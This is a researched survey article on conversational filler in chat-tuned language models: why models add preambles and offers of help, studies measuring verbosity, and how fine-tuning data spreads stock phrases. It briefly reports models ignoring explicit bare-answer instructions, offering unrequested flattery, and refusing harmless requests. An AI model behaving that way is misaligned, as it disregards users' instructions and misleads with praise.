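# Conversational filler and instruction following in chat-tuned language models

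## Requests for a bare answer and what chat models add

Conversational filler is text in a language model's reply that serves only the conversation and isn't part of the answer. It usually consists of greetings, praise for the question, and offers of further help. A language model is a program that writes by predicting, piece by piece, what text comes next. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have been further trained to behave as assistants, and much of their filler comes from that training. For a person reading in a chat window, filler is at worst a slight nuisance. It matters more when the user has asked for only the answer, and it can stop the work entirely when another program has to read the reply.

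Suppose a user writes: "What is the capital of Australia? Reply with the city's name only." The second sentence is a bare-answer request, an instruction to return the answer and nothing else. A model might reply in any of these ways:

- Canberra
- The capital of Australia is Canberra.
- The capital of Australia is Canberra. Let me know if you need anything else!

All three replies name the right capital, and someone who just wanted to know it would accept any of them, but only the bare "Canberra" does what the user asked. A program that compares the reply character by character with a stored answer accepts the bare name and rejects the other two, just as it would reject "Sydney".

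Programmers can write software that tolerates extra text. Parikh collected one-word answers from 94 models for *Forty Questions* (2026), and the clean-up code skips a lead-in such as "Sure, here is one:" and cuts "A common color is blue." down to "blue". But programmers have to write such rules in advance, guessing what the extra text will look like. In May 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* listed supporting the different needs of interactive chat and programmatic use among the default behaviours the company wanted from its models.

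### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

Language models read and write text in chunks called tokens. A common word is often a single token, while a rare one is often several. Training on a huge body of text has taught a base model only to predict the next token. Given the question about Australia, it writes a likely continuation. This may be the answer, or it may be another quiz question, since pages that contain one quiz question tend to contain more.

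Base models also don't reliably stop after giving the answer. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) examined a base checkpoint, a copy of a model saved before its later training, on a set of hard reasoning problems. Among replies that began with the correct answer, 62.66% continued into further text, with a mean length of 394 characters. One went from "So the answer is Yes." straight into part of a web address, which makes an exact comparison fail just as a pleasantry would. With further training, the share fell to 0.18%.

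Chat tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, has two main parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the replies in example conversations. In preference training, it becomes more likely to give the kinds of replies that people, or a model that predicts their judgments, prefer.

Hugging Face's programming guide *Chat templates* explains that a chat is still one long run of tokens. Software converts the messages into that run and inserts special markers to show who is speaking. One marker opens the assistant's turn; if a programmer leaves it out, the model may carry on writing the user's message instead of replying to it. The model ends its reply by emitting another marker, the end-of-turn token. A bare "Canberra" therefore depends on two predictions. The reply has to open with the city's name, though "The" or "Sure" would also be plausible, and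 the end-of-turn token has to come right after it, instead of a full stop, a remark about Parliament or an offer of help.

Developers can also supply a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's message. In one Hugging Face example, the system prompt describes a friendly chatbot that always talks like a pirate, and the model answers the user's question in pirate speech. A developer can also put "Give only the answer, with no introduction" in the system prompt. Either instruction is added as tokens at the start of the model's input, which changes how likely each continuation is but doesn't rule any out.

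*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) compared base models with their chat-tuned versions token by token and found that both ranked the same token first at most positions. The differences fell mainly on stylistic words, such as transitions and safety disclaimers. Tuning mattered more towards the beginning of the reply, where openers such as "Sure" appear. Chat tuning has grown a good deal since 2023, so the share of altered tokens may be larger in current models.

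A parser is a program that reads the model's output and requires it to be in a fixed form. Very often that form is JSON, a notation for data in which the example answer might appear as `{"capital": "Canberra"}`. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, points out that software that calls tools, extracts fields or classifies records takes the model's answer inside such a data structure. An ordinary JSON parser fails if the output opens with "Here is the JSON:", because it requires data from the first character.

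### Filler and other extra text

Much of what models add to an answer is not filler. The words "The capital of Australia is", for instance, restate the question. They are unnecessary and break the instruction in the example, but they are neither polite nor promotional. The table lists the common kinds of additions, with an invented example of each for the Canberra question.

| Kind of text | Specimen |
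|---|---|
| Preamble (filler before the answer) | Sure, here it is: |
| Closing offer (filler after the answer) | Let me know if you need anything else! |
| Restatement | The capital of Australia is … |
| Explanation | Parliament has met there since 1927. |
| Caveat | Many people expect Sydney. |
| Visible reasoning | Sydney is the largest city, but the government sits elsewhere, so … |
| Markdown formatting | `**Canberra**`, which a chat window displays in bold |
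| Code fence | The name between two lines of three backquotes, a mark that sets off code |

People object to filler, length and formatting separately. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses profiles of simulated users, one of whom dislikes opening praise and closers such as "I hope this helps!". Another dislikes long lists and heavy markdown, and a third wants short, casual explanations for beginners. The profiles were written for an experiment and do not show how many real users have these preferences, but the division is sensible. "Sure! Canberra." is short but contains filler, while four dense paragraphs on the city's founding may contain none.

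The additions also differ in what a reader would lose without them. An explanation may be the most useful part of a reply, and a caveat can prevent a mistake, but a reader loses no information if "Let me know if you need anything else!" is deleted. Some systems separate visible reasoning, the steps a model writes out while working toward an answer, from the reply. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* describes a format that puts this reasoning in a marked block, which a program can discard.

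Code fences are the clearest case of non-conversational extra text. In the forum thread *Gemini-2.5-flash-lite produces incorrect structured output*, a developer reported that the model fenced its JSON for some inputs, while the larger gemini-2.5-flash did not. A chat window would have displayed the fenced JSON in a box, but a parser fails on the first backquote.

Studies of "verbosity" usually count several kinds of added text together. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), Borisov, Gröger and colleagues count how many characters a reply has beyond the shortest sufficient answer, excluding markdown symbols and any reasoning the provider reports separately. They count greetings and extra facts alike, so a high score does not by itself mean a lot of filler.

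OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* uses "preamble" in a second sense, for a brief visible update that a developer requests at the start of a long task so that the user is not left looking at an empty screen. Such an update serves a purpose, unlike a "Sure, here it is:" before a single word.

### Wordy by default, or wordy after being told not to be

Without its second sentence, the example is just the question "What is the capital of Australia?" A model that answers in a full sentence and offers more help may be wordier than the user would like, but it has not disobeyed an instruction, because the user did not ask for a shorter answer.

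Borisov and colleagues studied this default behaviour by giving 76 models 304 prompts, including the Canberra question, with no system prompt. When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo returned one word, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-v3.2 added correct diameters and comparisons with Earth. A request to count the lines in a file needs only one short command, `wc -l file.txt`, but models often surrounded such commands with headings, explanations or a second copy of the code. These results do not show how the same models would have responded if the prompt had asked for the answer alone.

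When a prompt asks for a bare answer, any addition is a failure to follow the instruction. In *MultiLoKo*, a test of local knowledge in 31 languages, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) told models to answer curtly and produce only a number, name, location or the like. Chat models often departed from the required form, especially in English. Base models kept to it well, but they had seen five worked examples and the chat models had seen none, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of tuning and examples. The chat models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old by now.

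More recently, for *The One-Word Census* (2026), Parikh asked 105 models 96 questions such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Only 0.3% of the usable answers came from replies of more than one word. When Parikh left out the second sentence, the models replied in prose. Models that add words by default can therefore give a bare answer almost every time when the request is this plain. The 0.3% slightly understates how often they gave longer replies, because those of more than fifteen words were counted separately, among the 0.5% of attempts that yielded no usable answer. Naming a tree is also an easy test, because there is little to explain and nothing to format.

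Models also tend to comply when asked only for data. When Parikh asked 44 models to reply "with JSON only", 43 produced the requested structure at least 90% of the time. However, the scoring software extracted the answer from the structure by matching a pattern, so it may have missed a greeting in front of it. Unwanted preambles still occur. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers the company's current models, recommends the instruction "Respond directly without preamble" and advises developers to strip out any preamble that still appears.

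A request to be concise is stricter than no instruction about length but looser than a request for a bare answer. Borisov and colleagues cite 2025 work by Zhang and others in which models often used more words than necessary after being told to be concise. The complaint is fair, but "concise" sets no exact stopping point. "The capital of Australia is Canberra." is concise, and it violates the user's instruction only if the user asked for just the city's name.

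### Where developers run into it

Developers often report such failures on forums. People rarely post when things work, so the threads can't be used to estimate how often models fail, but they do show the problems that result.

*Reducing filler, fluff, and meta in responses?* describes a developer's use of GPT-3.5 to generate programming tutorials for a public website. Some of the generated text opened with "Sure, I can help with that. Here is the article:" or closed by inviting further questions, which makes no sense on a web page. The developer was just as annoyed by the bland concluding paragraph in nearly every article. Those paragraphs were about the subject, so they were padding, not filler. The developer did not post the original prompt, so it is unclear whether the model ignored an instruction or never received one.

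In *I can't counter the "Would you like..." question at the end*, a ChatGPT user complains that GPT-5 disobeys instructions not to end with a proposal for what to do next. The user wanted to feed the output directly into something else, but the instructions only changed the wording of the question. Another developer in the thread got rid of the questions on one prompt by laying out much the same instructions as a list under headings.

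In *How to get GPT to reply strictly to prompt*, a team that feeds model output into other programs reported frequent failures from extraneous content, which sometimes included praise of the prompt as a "rare insight". The praise is clearly filler, but the other added content is harder to judge because the team was asking open-ended questions, such as how the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions differed between two decades. Such questions have no reference answer to show where a good reply should end.

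The failures are clearest when the request is for JSON. In *AI Agent Ignores Prompt Instructions, Outputs Extra Text*, a developer had asked for the data "and nothing else", but the model first wrote something like "Okay, I will start processing..." and a parser rejected the output. Another developer, in *[Bug] Assistant API returns malformed JSON despite response_format=json_object*, had switched on OpenAI's JSON setting as well and still reported trailing explanations and code fences. Many people clean the replies themselves. A contributor to *Get consistent, well-formatted Markdown/JSON outputs from LLMs* shared a few lines of code that delete fences and the phrase "Here is the JSON:". In *How to request mistral:7b-instruct to skip returning context?*, a user generating test data wrote an entire parser to clean the output, even though the prompt forbade fences, comments and any text after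 the JSON.

Parsing can fail even when the model adds no filler. In the data-labelling case in *troubleshooting notparsable labels in llm classify*, a developer wanted a single word, "green" or "red", to record whether two scripts did the same job, and the labelling tool reported labels that it could not parse. The developer had also switched on an option that asks for an explanation. When someone in the thread asked what the model had written, the reply was "Just one word red".

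## How much unrequested text current models produce

In January 2026, Borisov and colleagues tested 76 models to measure how much extra text the models normally write, which can't be estimated from forum threads about what that text breaks. They named the test YapBench, after slang for talking too much.

### Extra characters on simple requests

Of the 304 prompts, 126 are factual questions with a short, fixed answer, such as "Who wrote 1984?" Another 118 ask for a single command or line of code. The other 60 contain almost no information, such as a row of dots, the number 42, or just the word "help". For every prompt, the researchers wrote a baseline, the shortest reply that is still correct and clear. The baseline is "George Orwell" for the question about 1984 and "Could you clarify your question?" for the row of dots. When reviewers kept disagreeing about a baseline, the researchers rewrote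 or dropped the prompt.

The score for a reply is max(0, L − B), where L and B are the lengths of the reply and the baseline in characters. A reply shorter than the baseline scores zero. In one example, the prompt is "Freezing point of water in Celsius?" and the baseline is "0", so B is 1. A wordy reply gives the temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, mentions standard atmospheric pressure, and adds that impurities can shift the freezing point. It has 147 characters and scores 146.

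Scoring a reply by the number of characters it has beyond a baseline answer does not separate filler from information. With "Canberra" as the baseline, "The capital of Australia is Canberra." scores 29. Adding the filler "Let me know if you need anything else!" raises the score by 39, and adding the fact "Parliament has met there since 1927." raises it by 37.

Borisov and colleagues took each model's median score for each of the three types of prompt, so that a few very long replies would not dominate. A model's overall index is the plain average of its three medians. The table gives some of the results, measured in extra characters.

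| Model | Factual questions | One-line coding tasks | Unclear messages | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36 | 14 | 18 | 22.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 38.5 | 14.5 | 81 | 44.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.5 | 21 | 190 | 86.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 217.5 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 8.5 | 21 | 272.5 | 100.7 |
| GPT-4o | 48.5 | 395.5 | 57.5 | 167.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5 | 257 | 334.5 | 226 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 130 | 441.5 | 283.5 | 285 |
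| GLM-4.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,199.5 | 1,427 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model in the ranking, came first of 76 entries. Some models have separate entries with reasoning mode on. The median entry produced about 274 extra characters, or a few sentences. Small differences in rank mean little, because the margin of error is about 17 characters for GPT-5.2 and 29 for Claude Opus 4.5.

The index also doesn't show how much a model's results vary by type of prompt. GPT-5 was the tersest model on factual questions but wrote a lot in reply to unclear messages. GPT-4o wrote little in reply to unclear messages but padded its one-line commands heavily. On factual questions, several leading models of late 2025 added around 50 characters, roughly the amount needed to put the answer in a full sentence.

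Unclear messages drew some of the strangest replies. Given only "42", Gemini 3 Flash wrote about Douglas Adams, molybdenum, the baseball player Jackie Robinson and Spider-Man, then asked whether the user was "just testing the supercomputer". Some baselines for these messages are themselves pleasantries, since a reply to "thanks" needs only "You're welcome."

Newer models tended to be only slightly wordier on YapBench, despite GPT-3.5 Turbo's first place. Across the 57 models with a known release date, the correlation between date and index was 0.21. Release date would then account for about 4% of the variation, and a correlation at least that strong would turn up by chance more than one time in ten. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites a much steeper trend, a 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that average output on benchmark questions grew about 2.2-fold a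 year for ordinary models and fivefold for reasoning models. Unlike the YapBench scores, these token totals can include reasoning that the user never sees.

The scores measure how wordy models are by default, not whether they disobey instructions. The researchers did not check whether the answers were right, so a model that answered "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital would get a perfect score of zero. They argue that nearly any chat model can answer such easy questions, which is reasonable for capitals and simple commands.

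### What the extra text consists of

In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) read and marked up 500 replies to learn how much of the surplus text was filler.

The researchers first gave 12 models 1,024 questions from each of five datasets. The questions came from sources such as Google and Bing searches, tweets and summaries of novels, and each had a reference answer, usually written by a person. The models' replies were nearly always longer than the references. For the questions about tweets, the references averaged 4 tokens, compared with 23 for GPT-4o mini, 45 for Gemma 2 9B and 1,672 for Phi-3-mini. The researchers cut off every reply at about 2,000 tokens, so many of Phi-3-mini's replies probably reached that limit before they were finished.

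After inspecting 300 replies, Poddar and colleagues defined six categories of content. Two of the researchers then marked the passages belonging to each category in another 500 replies, drawn evenly from the five datasets and ten models.

| Kind of content | Share of the text | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal answer | about 42% | Paris |
| Additional helpful information | about 21% | It is a center of art and culture. |
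| Irrelevant text | about 18% | By the way, I recently read about American recipes. |
| Reasoning or explanation | about 11.5% | First, you take 2 and add another 2 … |
| Conversational enhancement | about 5.2% | I hope that helps! |
| Redundant text | the remaining 2% or so | A closing summary of what the reply has already covered |

"Conversational enhancement" covers politeness, chatty touches and offers of further help, which is very close to filler as defined here. The replies contained more than three times as much irrelevant text as conversational enhancement. Much of it came from Phi-3 and Llama 3 models that kept going after answering. One reply to a question about converting 10 pm Eastern time to Australian time went on to discuss Halloween and the weather in North America. The researchers penalised repeated words, which may have made this worse, because the penalty can push a long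 reply towards increasingly odd vocabulary. If the irrelevant text is excluded, filler makes up about 6% of the rest.

The two annotators both marked the first 50 replies and agreed fairly well, with a score of 0.764 out of 1. They disagreed mostly about redundant text. Only one annotator marked each of the other 450 replies. Poddar and colleagues tried to automate the labeling with GPT-4o, but its labels scored just 0.391 against the human ones. Counting characters takes much less work than labeling replies, which probably explains why most studies of verbosity do not separate filler from explanation.

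### What extra text costs, and what shortening it saves

A model can process all of a prompt's tokens in parallel, but it writes its reply one token at a time, so the length of the reply has a large effect on how much energy a request uses. Providers also charge for every output token.

Borisov and colleagues calculated the cost of each model's extra tokens at its end-of-2025 price. For 1,000 of their short prompts, the extra tokens cost $2.71 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and $1.65 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4 had the third-lowest wordiness index, but its extra tokens cost $1.39 because each token was expensive. These sums are small for one person but add up for a company that sends millions of requests.

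Poddar and colleagues tested whether changes to the prompt could reduce unrequested text. "Answer briefly" shortened replies by about 38% on average. "Only provide the minimal answer" shortened them by about 60%, and by 88% in the best case. Word limits tailored to each question, predicted by a separate model trained on the lengths of reference answers, shortened replies by 53%. Adding ten sample questions with their answers had little effect because some models did not infer the intended length from them.

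Energy use fell by less than reply length did. The minimal-answer instruction cut energy use by 28% on average and by up to 58%, while the predicted word limits cut it by about 26%. The ten samples saved no energy because they barely shortened the replies and made every prompt much longer. These figures are software estimates of the power drawn by a single server with one graphics card, so the savings in a large data centre could differ.

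Asking the model for short answers worked better than retraining it. When the researchers fine-tuned Phi-3-mini on short answers written by people, its replies became about a quarter longer relative to the reference answers. They suspect that the training was too light to change the model's behavior, or that it disrupted the model's ability to end a reply.

Shorter replies generally matched the reference answers better overall, but they also left things out. With the minimal-answer instruction, the share of Gemma 2 9B's wording that matched the reference rose from 21% to 56%, while the share of the reference's wording that appeared in the reply fell from 57% to 37%. Poddar and colleagues describe the loss as marginal, which seems too generous for this model. However, a reply can omit some of the reference's words without losing information. Asked how many metres 29 cm is, Gemma replied "0.29",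 omitting the unit that the question had already given.

### When the user has already finished

Models can also write too much after the user has the answer they wanted. *NC-Bench* (Moore, An and colleagues, 2026) gives models the transcript of a short conversation and has them write the next turn. In one set of tests, the user has just received an answer and says something like "Got it" or "Thanks". The model passes if it replies with a short acknowledgement or nothing at all, and fails if it explains further.

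In one example, a user asks about Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance, gets a definition, and says "Got it." The suitable reply is "Glad to help clarify!", while the unsuitable one begins "In other words" and explains the idea again.

Models passed 75.2% of these tests. In 81% of the failures, or about a fifth of all cases, they kept answering. When the user said "never mind" or "forget it", they passed 83.6% of the time, but still kept answering in 57% of the failures. Sample prompts told the model to keep its turn to about one sentence, so a lack of guidance on length does not explain the failures.

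The results provide little evidence about large models, because six of the seven models tested were small open ones with 2 to 8 billion parameters, from the Granite, Llama and Qwen families. The seventh, Claude Haiku 4.5, passed 93% of the "Got it" tests, compared with 53% for the smallest Llama. Another language model graded the replies, and its pass-or-fail verdicts matched a human annotator's on 95% of a sample of 60.

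NC-Bench does not penalise filler. It counts both "You're welcome" and "Is there anything else you'd like to know?" as correct closings, because people use such phrases to end a conversation politely. If a user had asked for only the name of Australia's capital, adding that question after "Canberra" would break the instruction. The failures Moore and colleagues recorded were mostly surplus content, and a pleasantry would often have been a better reply.

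### Models released in 2026

The YapBench results described above cover models available at the end of 2025, though Borisov and colleagues also maintain an online leaderboard for newer ones. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for research on the verbal habits of newer models up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements of the latest releases. Much of the available evidence comes from the companies' own advice to developers, which describes tendencies but gives few figures.

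Claude Opus 5 is the clearest example of a model becoming wordier. Its replies are longer by default than those of earlier Opus models, according to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5*. It also often writes longer documents and tends to announce what it is about to do during long tasks. Lowering its "effort" setting mainly reduces how much it reasons before replying and does not reliably shorten the reply. Anthropic advises that a brief instruction to be concise works. In the system card, the technical report published with the model, Anthropic also described the model's replies in multi-turn safety tests as longer and more detailed than desirable.

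Opus 5 is not typical of current models. In its general guide, which covers the newer Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, Anthropic describes its latest models as less verbose than their predecessors, except for Opus 5. Claude Sonnet 5 usually gives shorter answers to simple lookups and longer ones to open-ended questions, according to Anthropic's guide to that model. OpenAI likewise describes GPT-5.5 as more concise and direct by default, and lets developers choose a lower verbosity setting.

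Independent figures exist mainly for long research tasks. *LifeSearch* (2026) tested 12 models in August 2026 on searching the web and writing reports. Claude Opus 5 averaged 12,264 characters per answer, 62% more than Claude Opus 4.8, which fits Anthropic's description. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the most, at 23,679 characters. Some of that length may be useful, since a research report has no obvious minimum length.

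*Legal Research Bench* (2026) offers a better standard of comparison because experts wrote reference answers to its legal questions. The references averaged 536 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 2,320. Stronger models tended to write longer answers, but length was probably not what made them accurate, since GPT-5.5 had the second-best results with only about 990 words. The extra text was largely section headings, background law and careful discussion of undisputed points, which is not filler, although a lawyer in a hurry might well object to it.

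### Pleasantries alone

Poddar and colleagues ran the only one of these studies that measured filler separately, using models from 2023 and 2024. Filler, such as greetings and offers of help, made up only 5.2% of the text, so deleting it would have shortened the output far less than asking for the minimal answer, which removed more than half. Filler was also a small part of DeepSeek-v3.2's reply on YapBench when asked who discovered penicillin. The reply opened with 29 characters of praise, "That's an excellent question!", and went on for several hundred words about Alexander Fleming, mice and the Nobel Prize.

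Filler can make up a small share of the text and still affect many replies. In about 19% of the replies that Poddar and colleagues annotated, the answer did not come first, and most of these opened with conversational text. Between a tenth and a fifth of replies therefore began with a preamble, which is often enough to be a real problem for a parser.

Asking for brevity does not always remove pleasantries. When told to "Answer briefly", Gemma 2 9B cut its instructions for connecting a phone to a television to three steps but still added "Let me know if you need detailed instructions!" When asked to leave out conversational phrases, it sometimes dropped useful explanations too.

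For models released in the second half of 2026, the closest evidence concerns praise. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on casual messages based on real conversations with ChatGPT. In the checks for flattery, the models offered unrequested praise 54% of the time. This rate is far higher than an ordinary user should expect, because Huang and colleagues selected messages that had drawn flattery or other unwanted behaviour from older models, and rewrote many others to make such behaviour more likely. The messages were also mostly small talk and personal matters, where compliments come more naturally than in answers to factual questions.

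## How example conversations teach opening and closing phrases

Chat models learn much of their filler from the example conversations in supervised fine-tuning. If many of the replies open with "Sure, here it is:" or end with an offer of help, the model learns these phrases along with the answers. Developers sometimes include them on purpose, to set a friendly tone, but sometimes nobody notices how common a phrase is in the data.

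### Learning to predict the assistant's words

Each training example follows a chat template that puts an end-of-turn token after the reply. The wording of the template's speaker markers seems to matter little. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) labelled the two speakers A and B, and their results barely changed.

During training, the model works through the reply and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. For an instruction x and a reply made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the loss is

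−log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each term is the penalty for one token. If the model gives the right token a probability of 1%, the penalty is about 4.6. At 90%, it is about 0.1. The user's words carry no penalty, because the model only has to learn to write the assistant's side. The training software averages the loss over many examples and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it.

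This loss weights filler and the answer equally. In the reply "Sure! Canberra.", a probability of 1% for "Sure" adds as much to the loss as a probability of 1% for "Canberra".

A model learns stock phrases easily because they recur. In a set of 10,000 examples, "Canberra" might appear in two replies, while "Sure" might open 3,000, on subjects from cooking to tax law. Training on each of those 3,000 replies raises the probability of "Sure" right after the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

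Training on one question can also change the first word of the reply to another. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, gives a formula for this effect, taken from earlier work by Ren and Sutherland. After one training step on a prompt x with the reply y, the log probabilities of the first token for a different prompt x′ change by approximately

−η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

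Here η is the step size, and G is the gap between the model's prediction and the actual first token of y. K measures how much an update on x also changes the model's output for x′, and A converts the result into log probabilities. Questions about cooking and tax law have little in common, but a chat template ends both with the marker that opens the assistant's turn. This probably makes K larger and helps an opener such as "Sure" spread from one subject to the other.

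Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned a model only on 1,000 school maths problems, whose solutions all end with four hash signs and the numerical answer. The model still gave sensible prose answers on other subjects, but it typically ended them with something like `####1`. Another model, which they trained only on recipes that open with a bulleted list of ingredients, began its answer about the names of US states with a hyphen. Both were small models of a type that is now old.

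### Stopping or continuing after the answer

After writing "The capital of Australia is Canberra.", the model can finish with the end-of-turn token or write "Let", the start of "Let me know if you need anything else!" Many other tokens are possible, but for simplicity we consider only these two.

Suppose 70 out of 100 similar training examples stop at this point and 30 continue with "Let". If the model gives stopping a probability of p, the combined loss is −70 log p − 30 log(1 − p), which is lowest when p = 0.7. Training therefore pushes the model towards the proportions in its examples.

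How often users see the offer also depends on how the software picks tokens. If it draws them at random according to their probabilities, about 30% of replies will include the offer. If it always takes the most probable token, none will. But if 60 of the 100 examples had included the offer, always taking the most probable token would add it to every reply.

The closing offer depends largely on whether its first word is "Let". After that word, "me know if" is a likely continuation even for a base model, because the phrase is common in the ordinary text it was trained on.

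Learning when to stop also does much to make a base model usable as an assistant. Hewitt and colleagues got a base model to follow instructions without further training by combining its predictions with three hand-written rules. One rule gradually raised the probability of the end-of-turn token as the reply grew longer, another penalised repeated words, and the third changed the probabilities of 15 tokens. A language model acting as judge preferred the results to a fine-tuned model's replies in 24.4% of comparisons, up from 2.4% for the unaided base model. Removing the stopping rule lowered the figure to 10.4%, a bigger drop than removing either of the other rules caused. One of the replies began "Sure! Kickball is a lot like baseball", so chatty openers can appear without fine-tuning.

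Example conversations can also teach a model to stop early. Tülu 3 is an open model that the Allen Institute for AI built from Meta's Llama 3.1, with fully public training data. The data include tasks with headings such as "Context:" that ask for answers like "YES" or "No". In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) put 1,500 logic questions into the same layout without asking for short answers. Tülu 3's replies became 70% shorter on average, often shrinking to a single word, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2 7B, which had different training data, hardly changed. The layout made Tülu 3 more likely to stop early, as a request for a bare answer is meant to do.

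### Which words chat tuning changes

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin and colleagues found that chat tuning mainly changes stylistic words. They used tuned models to generate replies to 1,000 prompts, always taking the most probable token. At every position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the reply so far, and checked how it ranked the tuned model's token. They called a position unshifted if the base model ranked that token first, marginal if it ranked it second or third, and shifted if it ranked it lower.

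On average, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, and 92.2% were unshifted or marginal. Between about 5% and 8% were shifted, depending on the models compared. The shifted tokens included "Thank", "Hello", "glad", the "Great" of "Great question", and "Here", which often introduces a list, as well as refusal words such as "cannot" and "sorry". The tuned models often added words that encouraged users to ask more questions. However, Lin and colleagues gave frequent tokens as examples and did not report a percentage for style, or for filler specifically.

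The share of shifted tokens probably understates how much filler the tuning adds, because the base model predicted each token from the text the tuned model had already written. In a reply that opens "Thank you for asking!", the base model may rank "Thank" low, but "you" is an obvious next word after "Thank". A whole pleasantry can then count as one shifted token.

Lin and colleagues also produced the assistant style without tuning, by placing three example conversations in a base model's prompt. The replies in these examples affirm the user's question, go through the subject in detail and end with an engaging summary. Llama 2 7B then averaged 200 words per reply, compared with 87 after plain examples, and its engagement score rose from 3.23 to 4.65 out of 5. Part of the change may be due to the added system prompt, which the plain version didn't have.

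Later work supports the idea that tuning has its greatest effect at the start of a reply. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the effective number of plausible next tokens, which is 1 if the next token is certain and 10 if ten tokens are equally likely. At the start of a reply, tuning could cut this number from 12 to 1.2, which is roughly the value when one token has a probability of 95% and another has 5%.

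Yang and colleagues also had a small tuned model supply the next word whenever a larger base model's prediction was uncertain. Most of these words came early in the reply, and they made the base model's continuation more predictable. The researchers suggest that openers such as "Sure" lead into continuations that were already likely in the base model. In a 7-billion-parameter version of the open model OLMo 2, supervised fine-tuning narrowed the choice of tokens more than preference training did, but in the 13-billion version preference training narrowed it more. Both comparisons used story writing, which involves few pleasantries.

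*The Imitation Game* (2026) repeats Lin and colleagues' comparison on reasoning and maths problems. After supervised fine-tuning, 78.9% of positions were unshifted and 5.5% were shifted, close to the 2023 figures. The shifted words are presumably different from those in the 2023 study, since the training aimed at better reasoning rather than a friendlier manner.

Researchers disagree about the superficial alignment hypothesis, a broader claim that a model gains almost all its knowledge and ability in its original training, and that chat tuning only teaches it which style and format to use. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that scores on standard tests kept rising with more fine-tuning examples, and they call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of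 the difference between base and tuned models is stylistic, but argues that reasoning may be less superficial. The disagreement arises partly because the hypothesis is vague. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that some supporters emphasise how few examples a model needs, while others emphasise how few parameters have to change or how much a prompt can do alone. The dispute is about what else tuning teaches, and even the critics' results are consistent with it teaching style quickly.

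### Deleting a phrase and training again

Comparing tokens shows what tuning changed, but not which examples caused the change. A more direct test is to delete a phrase from the examples and retrain the model. Murray and colleagues did this with "I hope it is correct", which Tülu 3 often puts at the end of a maths solution. The pattern occurs in more than 100,000 of the roughly 940,000 training examples. When a problem had parts numbered 1 and 2, the reply included the phrase 93% of the time.

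The researchers retrained the model with varying numbers of these examples, leaving the phrase in some and deleting it from others. When no example contained the phrase, the model never wrote it. In the other runs, its frequency depended on the mix of examples with and without it, much as the loss calculation predicts. The phrase therefore came from the fine-tuning data, not from the base model's original training.

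Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, had already noticed the phrase in a sample of Tülu 3's data. They found that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta tuned from the same base model, never used it. Tülu 3 even added it to some programming answers, mainly when the prompt had several parts and featured a character, like many of the maths problems.

Murray and colleagues found a similar accident with the preamble "Sure here is the code". Tülu 3 tends to omit it when the prompt contains the exact words "Write a Python function", so a small change in wording can affect whether the user gets a preamble. The effect appears in the model's 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions. Preference training and later reinforcement learning change the effect's strength but don't remove it. But the researchers didn't delete this preamble from the data and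 retrain.

The retraining experiment gives good evidence that example conversations caused one odd phrase in one family of models, which were trained without the later stages. There is still no similar test of common pleasantries, such as "Sure" or "Let me know if you need anything else!" The closest experiment went in the opposite direction, making the training replies warmer. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 replies from people's conversations with ChatGPT in a warmer tone, keeping the meaning the same, and then trained models on them. The models became less reliable, but warmth involves much more than stock phrases, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of those phrases.

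### Phrases that pass between models

Tülu 3 learned the phrase "I hope it is correct" from maths examples that another language model wrote. Jiang and colleagues traced the phrase to a formatting instruction that the developers had given that model. The other model was following the instruction, but Tülu 3 used the phrase for people who had never requested it.

Developers were already training models on other models' writing in 2023. *Securing Large Language Models* (2024) names Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala as early models whose makers collected training data from proprietary systems. Alpaca's set contained 52,000 instructions with replies. This was a cheap way to get example conversations. According to *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), models trained on ChatGPT's output matched its fluent, confident style but had weak factual accuracy. Adding more of ChatGPT's replies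 brought the style even closer.

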